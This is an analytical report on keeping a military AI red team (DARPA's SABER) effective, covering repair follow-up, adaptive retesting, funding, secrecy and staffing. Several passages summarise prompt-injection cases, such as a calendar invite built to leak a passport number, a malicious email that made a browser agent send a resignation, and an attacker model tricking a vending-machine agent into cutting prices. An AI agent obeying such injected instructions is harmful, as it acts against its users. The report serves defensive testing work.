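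A red team that was asked about one vehicle can easily forget the entry for other affected systems. Majumdar and colleagues want standard reports of AI flaws, with tags that a coordination centre can use to send each report to everyone who needs it. In their example, Meta subscribes to all reports tagged with the name of one of its models. An armed force could do the same for a camera or perception model that several vehicles share, although secrecy would limit who could subscribe.

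### SABER leaves the repairs to others

SABER gives the blue team feedback but leaves the repairs to that team. The programme's public documents don't specify a format for the feedback or require anyone to respond to it. The process diagram on DARPA's slides has no arrow from experiment results to the vehicle's owners.

It makes sense to keep repairs out of the red team's work, because a team that designed a repair would later have to attack it and might be slow to find fault with it. Repairs would also compete for money in a short programme whose hypothesis is about attack tools, and frequent changes to the vehicle would make it harder to tell whether those tools had improved. The two jobs also require different skills, and someone who is good at placing an emitter near a sensor may know little about training a perception model.

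The findings may never lead to repairs, because the blue teams have targets of their own. The ground vehicle's developers, for example, are supposed to raise its average speed. A repair that took six weeks or made the vehicle more cautious would set them back, and nothing in the published plan rewards them for making it. A red team that never attacks a repaired vehicle also gets no practice at getting round repairs, which a real enemy would have to do.

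This second argument seems stronger, but it doesn't require the red team to do the repairs. The team can retest repairs and stay independent as long as it doesn't design them. The process still lacks a sponsor who requires the owner to answer every finding in writing, perhaps within 30 days, with either a repair date or a signed acceptance. European bank rules already work roughly like this, since the public authority receives the bank's repair plan. SABER's schedule has room for a trial, because three months separate the second and third experiments on each system. The blue team could repair one fault in that time, and the red team could use a few runs to retest it.

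The two sides could also work together after an assessment. Majumdar and colleagues mention "purple teaming", an established cybersecurity practice in which red and blue teams cooperate to find weaknesses and improve the response. Spending an afternoon replaying the attack together would probably teach the developers more than a written report, and it wouldn't break the rule against contact during the experiment.

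### Why replaying old attacks overstates a repair

Rerunning the original attack is a weak test of a repair. The developers knew exactly what the attack looked like when they made the repair, and the red team had tuned it to a model that is no longer in use. If the attack now fails, the weakness may be gone, or the attack may only need retuning for the retrained model, which an enemy would do.

In research on image classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that anyone who modifies a defence after testing it must test it again with an attack that takes the new defence into account. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as only a sanity check. More recently, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language-model defences that withstand fixed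 attacks often fail against attackers who adapt.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, its language model. The attacks are indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task for a user. In one test, a user asks for a summary of a calendar invitation, and text hidden in the invitation is meant to make Gemini pass on the user's passport number. The attacking software tries a text, checks whether it worked and revises it. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of three attack methods succeeded in more than 70% of cases in every setting, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to produce.

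The developers trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with the responses it should have given. They then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The next table gives the success rates when attackers could instead adapt to each model.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
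|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training lowered attack success rates by an average of about 47 percentage points across the six comparisons, but the best attack on the calendar lost almost none of its strength. The developers had included the email tool in the training and deliberately left out the calendar, so the calendar is the better test of whether the training carried over to new situations. Adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap between 18% and 94.6%, because the replayed prompts covered five other tools and the higher figure is the worst single result. Even so, Shi and colleagues say that the replay alone would have misled them about the model's robustness.

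Adding a second layer of defence, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information, greatly reduced the success rate of the best calendar attack, to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the retrained Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that a user may sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust. The tests covered only the model, without the further safeguards in the public version of Gemini.

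Shi and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. Training protects against known attacks, but they consider its effect on unknown ones impossible to quantify. They used the same attack methods in training and testing, and tested only attacks meant to provoke a single extra action.

Old attacks are still worth replaying because they can catch a weakness that has returned or one that an adapted attack misses. When Shi and colleagues tried three attack methods against eight defences on Gemini 2.0, the old attack did better than the one adapted to the defence in 8 of the 24 cases. They suspect that some defences gave the attacking software confusing feedback without removing the weakness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also treats it as a warning sign if an adapted attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, because the adaptation may have been poor.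 A red team should run both attacks and judge the defence by whichever is more successful.

The red team should also combine the results of its stored attacks site by site, counting a site as a failure if any attack succeeds there. Suppose three old attacks each still fool a vehicle at two of ten sites, and the sites are all different. Each attack alone has a 20% success rate, but an enemy who knew which one to use at each site would have a 60% success rate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends calculating the rate this second way, by taking the strongest attack on each image before averaging over the images.

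The adapting team needs more than one attempt. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, sets up 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker changes its approach after each round based on the target's response. In the first round alone, the attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time. A tester who stopped there would report a nearly perfect defence before the attacker had adapted.

Field teams can't keep adapting their attacks forever, so they should set a budget in advance, such as five staff-days and ten runs, and report "no success within that budget" instead of "fixed". The effort an attack takes is also a useful measure. CSET suggests comparing how far testers have to change a prompt to get past different versions of a language model. For the sheet on the track, the equivalent might be its size. If a one-metre sheet no longer works but a three-metre one does, the repair has helped, because a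 supervisor is much more likely to notice the larger sheet.

### Attack and repair as a continuous loop

OpenAI has gone further than most developers in joining the two activities. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes work on an agent that clicks and types in a web browser for the user. The company trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction, a simulator predicts how the agent would react, and the attacker revises its attempt. The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

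After the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI retrained the agent against them, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users by late December 2025. It gave no attack success rates from before and after the repair. A spokesperson declined to say whether successful attacks had measurably fallen, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. The case shows that a company can turn a finding into a released repair, but not how well the repair worked. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

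In July 2026, OpenAI published figures for a later version of this work. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that trains at the same time as the models it attacks. The attacker earns a reward for causing a failure, and each defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. OpenAI has used successively stronger attackers of this kind in training every production model since GPT-5.3. An early version discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the new model had become safer merely by refusing more legitimate requests, and found that it hadn't.

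GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of one category of GPT-Red's attacks. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the model was best prepared for this attacker, even though the test situations were new to it. A freshly trained attacker or an outside team would provide stronger evidence, and OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party testers. It also reports that its latest model resists more than 97% of attacks on several older tests, which leaves those tests little room to show further progress. OpenAI says continued training has turned up new threats.

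Majumdar and colleagues cite Microsoft's review of its red teaming of 100 generative AI products for the point that much red teaming concentrates on the model and neglects how weaknesses appear in the product around it. A retest that covers only the model can also miss those weaknesses. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a complete system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red developed its attacks on a simulated copy, then used them on the live agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws but was still testing new safeguards in July, so by the standard above that finding remained open.

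### What should trigger a new assessment

The table gives a first check for each change that could make an old result unreliable, and the cost of skipping it.

| Change | First check | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Run all stored images through it, then adapt the attacks with the worst consequences | An old weakness returns on every vehicle that receives the model |
| New sensor or sensor settings | Repeat the unattacked runs and the physical attacks with the real device | The owner guards against flaws in a discarded camera and knows nothing about the new one |
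| New mission or location | Rate every open and accepted finding again | A delay that was harmless on the old mission loses a vehicle on the new one |
| New class of attack | Reproduce it on the current model | Every regression test passes while an enemy uses a route that none of them covers |
| A repair | Run the original and adapted attacks, then the ordinary course | The owner pays for a repair that doesn't work and relaxes other precautions |

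A better model needs the same checks as any other new model. Google DeepMind has run its attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and Shi and colleagues saw large gains in ability but no matching gain in robustness. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. Perception models may behave differently from language models, but a higher score on the test range would still be a poor reason to skip the checks.

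Few of these changes justify a week on the range by themselves. If every retraining required one, developers would retrain less often and leave ageing models in service longer. The developers could instead run the stored images through each new model as part of their normal release procedure, and call in the red team if any old attack succeeds or the change is large. They should notify the team of every release, because it has no other reliable way of knowing that the model has changed.

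### What is different for vehicles and drones

Google and OpenAI can try thousands of attacks on a model and then quickly replace it for all their users. The owner of a vehicle fleet may have to retrain the model, test it outdoors and install it one vehicle at a time. Suppose 40 vehicles share the weakness to the printed sheet. Retraining takes six weeks and testing takes two, after which mechanics can update five vehicles a week. The vehicles stay exposed for an average of 12.5 weeks each, or 500 vehicle-weeks across the fleet.

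| Plan | Vehicle-weeks of exposure |
|---|---|
| As described | 500 |
| Retrain in three weeks instead of six | 380 |
| Update ten vehicles a week instead of five | 420 |
| Add a temporary rule after one week that stops half the attacks | 270 |
| Add a temporary rule after one week that stops all of them | 40 |

The temporary rule might require a supervisor to check the camera image whenever a vehicle reports water on a track that should be dry. Even a rule that works only half the time helps more here than doubling the speed of retraining or installation. But the checks take up the supervisor's attention, and an enemy could exploit the rule by scattering sheets along the route, so it shouldn't replace the repair.

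Regression tests also use up range time. The seven-day assessment described earlier has room for 60 attack runs. If the team repeats each old attack ten times, six closed findings will fill the week and leave no runs for new attacks. The team could instead reserve 12 runs for old attacks, using most of them for the worst findings and the rest for findings chosen at random, so that the developers can't predict which repairs the team will check. It would test the other old attacks indoors, on recorded images and in front of the real camera.

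Google's separation of the email and calendar tools is worth copying. If the developers retrain the terrain model on images of one sheet on one track, the red team should retest with a new print on a different track. Otherwise a pass may mean only that the model has learned to recognise that sheet.

Simulation can provide some of the attempts that a team can't make in the field. GPT-Red's attacks on a simulated vending-machine agent also worked on the live one, but a simulator can copy a software agent much more closely than mud or glare. A vehicle team could use simulation to adapt an attack to the repaired model, then test the best two or three versions at the range. If they all fail there, the team should check them indoors with the real camera before concluding that the repair worked, because the attacks may have worked only in the simulator.

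## Keeping the team current over the years

A regression test is useful only if the red team still has the people, tools and money to run it when an old weakness returns. A team can lose all of these without an obvious failure, because it can keep running assessments and writing up findings while its attacks fall further behind those of a real enemy. The table lists five causes of this decline, with a sign and a remedy for each.

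| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The money ends or nobody owns the team | The team has funding for only a few more months | A named owner who asks for money before the current contracts run out |
| Buying takes too long | New tools arrive after their targets have changed | Standing contracts that allow small orders within weeks |
| Secrecy keeps out people and ideas | No outsider has challenged the team's methods for a year | Tiered release, and outsiders who get clearances in advance |
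| The technology changes | Armed forces field AI that the team can't attack | A few people who study the new kind of system before it enters service |
| People leave | Only one person can use some of the tools | Two people for every skill |

### Money and an owner

DARPA plans to discuss SABER's possible next steps at a final meeting in month 23 of 24, which is December 2027 if the programme started in February 2026. An organisation that waited for that meeting before requesting money could hardly start paying for the team before October 2028, when the next federal financial year begins. The known contracts with fixed dates end in January 2028, so the team would have no funding for about eight months, and many of the specialists would move to other work. A future owner could avoid most of this gap by requesting money after the ground-vehicle series, which should end around February 2027,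 and withdrawing the request if the drone series disappoints.

A permanent team needn't cost a large sum. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), a record of BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract, estimates that the work employs nine people on average, or about $216,000 per person per year. At that rate, a permanent core of 12 would cost about $2.6 million a year, not counting range time, vehicles and equipment. Even SABER is funded in instalments. When less than a fifth of the contract period had passed, DARPA had committed 42% of BAE's money and, according to HigherGov (2026), 48% of Lockheed Martin's.

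Finding an owner may be harder. DARPA said it hoped to hand over SABER's results to organisations including the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Army's Threat Systems Management Office and US Cyber Command. Bastian also mentioned the National Security Agency to SIGNAL Media.

DOT&E would be a natural place for an independent team, because Congress created it in 1983 to oversee weapons testing separately from the people who buy the weapons. But in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to cut staff and any function that was redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, counted the civilian posts in each unit, and the table shows the three most relevant to SABER.

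| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The cyber unit has almost recovered, but the land and air units, which would presumably oversee ground vehicles and drones, have not. The whole office had 45 posts in January 2026, up from 30 after the cuts. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes.

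In August 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter from members of Congress who want the Pentagon to reverse the cuts. Drawing on GAO's findings, the letter says that staff at the Pentagon office that was cut had no access to a central store of test data for about two months, because the Pentagon had ended its contract with the institute that managed the store. They also had trouble finding secure rooms for classified work. A red team needs both the stored data and the secure rooms to compare this year's attacks with a baseline from three years ago.

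Congress has tried to protect the office. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. This requirement is general, so the money would cover AI red teaming only if the office treated that as part of its job. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that by May the office had missed a deadline for telling Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

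A team can also fall out of date because it gets too few systems to test. DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. In February 2026 it included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and new equipment. The letter quotes GAO's concern that the armed services may be using such routes to avoid operational tests. New AI-enabled drones seem likely to come through these routes. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, including testing iteratively and involving testers earlier. According to the letter, the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August.

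The other two partners each suit part of the job. A threat systems office exists to supply realistic enemies for tests and training, which is close to what SABER does, but the Army's is part of an organisation that buys equipment. Cyber Command has skilled attackers and already accredits red teams, but it works on networks, not in the field. One workable arrangement would give the Army's office the budget and staff, borrow cyber specialists from Cyber Command, and leave DOT&E to choose the targets and judge the results. Judging takes fewer people than attacking, so even a reduced DOT&E might manage it, and the attackers would no longer judge their own results.

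Whoever takes over will also need the legal right to change the contractors' software. DARPA said it would consider how each bidder's intellectual property terms affected the government's ability to pass the technology on. If a supplier keeps the right to make changes and then stops updating the software, the team has the same problem as with an abandoned toolkit, even if it has a copy of the code.

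### Slow purchasing and faster attackers

DARPA tried to speed up contracting by announcing in advance the profit range it would accept, 8.6% to 9.6%, so that nobody would have to negotiate it. The start still slipped from November to February, and almost nine months passed between the proposal deadline on 6 May 2025 and the first known contracts. Because DARPA chose targets close to entering service, the first of them could be in use before the red team attacks anything.

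Attackers' tools have been improving quickly. One way to track this is to measure tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them, then find the longest ones AI systems can complete reliably. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months on a measure from the research organisation METR that mostly covers software work. On the institute's own cyber tasks, recent systems exceeded the earlier trend. If the 4.2-month doubling time held, task length would increase by a factor of 1.6 in three months, 4.4 in nine, and more than 50 over SABER's 24 months.

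These figures describe work at a computer, so they apply only in part to a team that attacks vehicles. They bear on cyber intrusion and perhaps on designing a patch, but someone still has to print the patch, carry it to the track and wait for the right light. If a kill chain takes two days for the intrusion and three for printing and placing the patch, using AI to cut the intrusion to two hours would still leave a chain of more than three days. A system that can complete tasks twice as long also doesn't necessarily cause twice as much damage.

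The red team can use the same AI systems as its enemies, but slow purchasing puts it further behind them. If a new model takes a year to reach the team's classified network, the team is almost three doublings behind anyone who had it on release day. A permanent team should therefore record how long it waits for models, computing and attack tools.

The team's owner could do the slow contracting work beforehand by holding one competition and signing open agreements with several suppliers, then order small pieces of work as techniques pass the intake gates. These agreements need renewing every few years and favour the companies that won the first competition. The owner should therefore reserve some of the money for newcomers, since the supplier with the best emitter in 2030 may not exist yet.

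### What secrecy protects and what it slows

Secrecy helps protect systems while their flaws are being fixed. If a printed sheet makes 40 vehicles slow down and mechanics need two months to update them all, publishing the attack before they start would give an enemy two months to use it. But secrecy rules also make it slower to bring in new people and ideas.

Everyone at SABER's exercises needs a Secret clearance, and foreign organisations can't take part in the programme. Permanent residents of the US can do some of the research, but DARPA told universities to plan how they would keep non-citizens away from the classified parts. The solicitation had a 90-day allowance for approved premises, but DARPA's stricter answers to bidders required lead contractors to be able to store Secret material before the award. One bidder wrote that approval of a new secure facility can take more than six months,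 which DARPA neither confirmed nor disputed. A three-person company with a clever new attack would struggle to meet any of these timetables.

The red team can read other people's papers, but it can't share its own work as easily. Contractors need DARPA's permission to publish anything about the programme, and bidders who wanted money for conferences had to explain how attending would help. As a result, few outsiders will be able to point out mistakes in the team's methods. DARPA does expect "a good amount" of the research between exercises to be unclassified, so some openness is possible.

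A team could use that room for tiered release, giving different readers different amounts of detail about the same finding. The table shows how this would work for the printed sheet that a vehicle misidentified as water.

| Readers | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's owner and cleared members of the team | The vehicle, the print file, the site and the measured speeds | At once |
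| Developers and researchers who sign an agreement | The type of model, the conditions, and images that reproduce the fault | Within 30 days, if the owner agrees |
| Everyone | The kind of mistake, the test method, and roughly how much of the laboratory effect survived outdoors | After the repair, or after a year unless an official renews the restriction |

The main objection is that harmless details can become harmful in combination. The Pentagon has used this argument about DOT&E's annual reports, which were unclassified and public for years. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the office removed them from its website. According to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of a report by Responsible Statecraft, officials said adversaries could use AI to combine the unclassified data into a map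 of American weaknesses. The letter's signatories reply that the law requires a public version and that openness helps ensure serious faults are fixed.

A reader who learned that one type of terrain model misclassifies printed patterns as water, and found out elsewhere which vehicles use it, could begin to plan an attack. One reviewer should therefore consider all proposed releases together, along with earlier ones. The case for secrecy is much weaker for test methods than for results. An enemy gains little from knowing how many unattacked runs the team drives or how it calculates a success rate, and these are the things outside scientists are best able to correct. A cautious team could publish its methods freely and withhold most of its results.

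Besides clearing a few outsiders in advance, the team could give other outsiders an unclassified version of each problem on a substitute model. They could then contribute ideas within weeks, and the cleared team would test those ideas on the real vehicle.

### When the target is no longer a classifier

SABER tests models that classify or detect, but the US military is quickly adopting other kinds. The AI strategy that the Department of War launched in January 2026 has seven flagship projects, and one of them, Agent Network, covers AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the Army began building agents for a few cyber jobs in April and by October was planning an entire cyber protection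 team of them. A person still checks the agents' work, and the Army retrains them as needed. Because the agents may change from week to week, a quarterly field exercise couldn't keep up with them.

Much of what a SABER-style team knows would still be useful for work on language models. DARPA thinks experience with language models is likely to help SABER, and there is no obvious reason why the reverse shouldn't also be true. No published trial has tested this, so the table below is a judgement.

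| What the team has | Use against language and vision-language models | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement, access levels and kill chains | Almost unchanged | Limits on what an agent may do with its tools |
| Cyber intrusion and data poisoning | Mostly unchanged, since these models also have pipelines and stored data | Knowledge of the documents and services the model reads |
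| Printing, projection and emitters | Useful if the model receives camera or sensor data | Attacks that change a description or a decision, not only a label |
| Proof tests on a stored model | Useful, with more repeats because the answers vary | A rule for deciding when two different answers mean the same thing |
| Speed as a measure of damage | Little use for a model that produces text | Measures of how the output changes a person's decision |

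Suppose a vehicle has a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and answers in words. The team lays its printed sheet on the track, and the supervisor gets a message from the model that the route is flooded. The team's printing skills still apply, but timing the vehicle no longer measures the attack's effect, because the vehicle may not slow down until the supervisor reads the message and decides what to do. The team now needs a group of supervisors, a realistic workload and a count of wrong decisions, which is closer to a psychology experiment.

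The model in a system can also change for reasons unrelated to engineering. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reported that the language model behind Project Maven's interface was Anthropic's Claude, even though the defence secretary had called the company a supply-chain risk. If such a dispute led to a change of supplier, attacks tuned to the old model might immediately stop working. The team should test its attacks on models from at least two suppliers, as it would with perception models of different designs.

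Moving everyone to language models would be a mistake, because it would reopen the gap that SABER was meant to fill, and vehicles stay in service much longer than AI trends last. A team of 12 could assign two or three people to the new systems and have them attack a borrowed one every quarter. The team should expand this group when the first such system appears on its owner's list of planned equipment, because waiting until the system is in the field would put the team a year behind.

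### Keeping people who are hard to replace

An AI red team needs people with rare combinations of skills, such as machine learning and radio engineering, and most candidates also need a clearance. Suppose a team of 12 loses 20% of its members a year and takes nine months to recruit, clear and train each replacement. On average, it will be almost two people short. After four years, about five of the original 12 will remain.

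How the team divides its skills matters as much as how many people leave. If it needs six skills and each depends on a single specialist, it has a 74% chance of losing at least one skill within a year. If the 12 people form six pairs, with each pair sharing one skill, the chance of losing both members of any pair falls to 22%. These figures assume that people leave independently. In practice, several may go together when a contract ends or a respected colleague leaves, so the real risk is higher.

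Recent staff cuts suggest that a government team can't count on replacing people quickly. The Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by more than 78,000 people in 2025, about 10%, partly through a hiring freeze, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on an audit. National laboratories and contractors, which also supply people to teams like SABER's, have separate budgets and may be steadier sources of staff.

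The work can drive people away. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare red teamers with social media content moderators. Both may see disturbing material repeatedly. Red teamers also have to think like harassers or terrorists, which can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. Non-disclosure agreements can stop workers from talking about their conditions, and some companies use contractors, who have less job security. The essay is about generative AI and presents no new data, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

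Someone who prints patches for a terrain model will rarely see disturbing material, but the essay's point about isolation applies strongly to secret work. Gillespie and colleagues regard support from people in similar jobs as one of the best protections, but a cleared specialist may have only a dozen colleagues they can talk to about their day. Regular meetings with other cleared red teams would help, and would also spread techniques. If the team starts testing language models, it will also need the rest of the essay's advice, such as warning people about content and letting them decline a topic.

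Automation could make up for some of the losses, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that it may hide the work people still do and draw money away from looking after them. On a vehicle team, the hidden work might be checking hundreds of automated findings. A manager who counts only the findings could credit the automation for the work of two exhausted reviewers.

### Signs to review each quarter

The head of the team could review five numbers every quarter. The table gives invented figures for a team with 12 tools and six skills.

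| Sign | A year ago | Now | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days from a technique's publication to a field-ready tool | 180 | 240 | Drop the slow ones |
| Tools that still pass their proof test | 11 of 12 (92%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | Retire tools that fail, or make the test easier |
| Findings in the past 12 months from techniques under a year old | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 18 (17%) | Rename an old technique |
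| Skills that only one person has | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | List someone who has only watched a demonstration |
| Months of work with committed funding | 14 | 11 | Count money that somebody has promised |

Reading the numbers together can help identify a cause. If the three failing tools all belong to skills that lost a specialist in the spring, those departures would also explain why new tools take longer and why fewer findings come from recent techniques. The team would then need to hire and train people, and reading more research papers would only lengthen its queue. If every tool still passed and no skill depended on one person, a rise from 180 to 240 days would instead suggest slow purchasing or too little range time.

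The first number is the easiest to get wrong by accident. Suppose three techniques became field-ready this quarter, after 150, 180 and 240 days, while two others, published 400 and 500 days ago, are still not ready. The median for the three finished techniques is 180 days, which suggests no change, but the median for all five is 240. The team should count every technique that has passed screening and report abandoned candidates separately.

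The proof-test figure can also mislead. If the team retired its three failing tools, the figure would rise to nine out of nine, although the team could do less than before. So the review should show how many tools the team retired during the year. Even if retirements haven't inflated it, a figure of 100% means only that the tools still work against the stored model, so the team should compare it with the tools' results against current vehicles.

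The share of findings from new techniques is the hardest measure to interpret. It may fall because the team has stopped learning, or because the owner has left old weaknesses open and the old attacks still work. The list of unrepaired findings will usually show which. The counts are also so small that a gap as large as the one between 8 of 20 and 3 of 18 would arise by chance more than 10% of the time, so one poor reading is a reason to look more closely but not yet to reorganise the team. An outside reviewer should decide which techniques count as new, because the team can make almost any attack seem new by describing it in enough detail.
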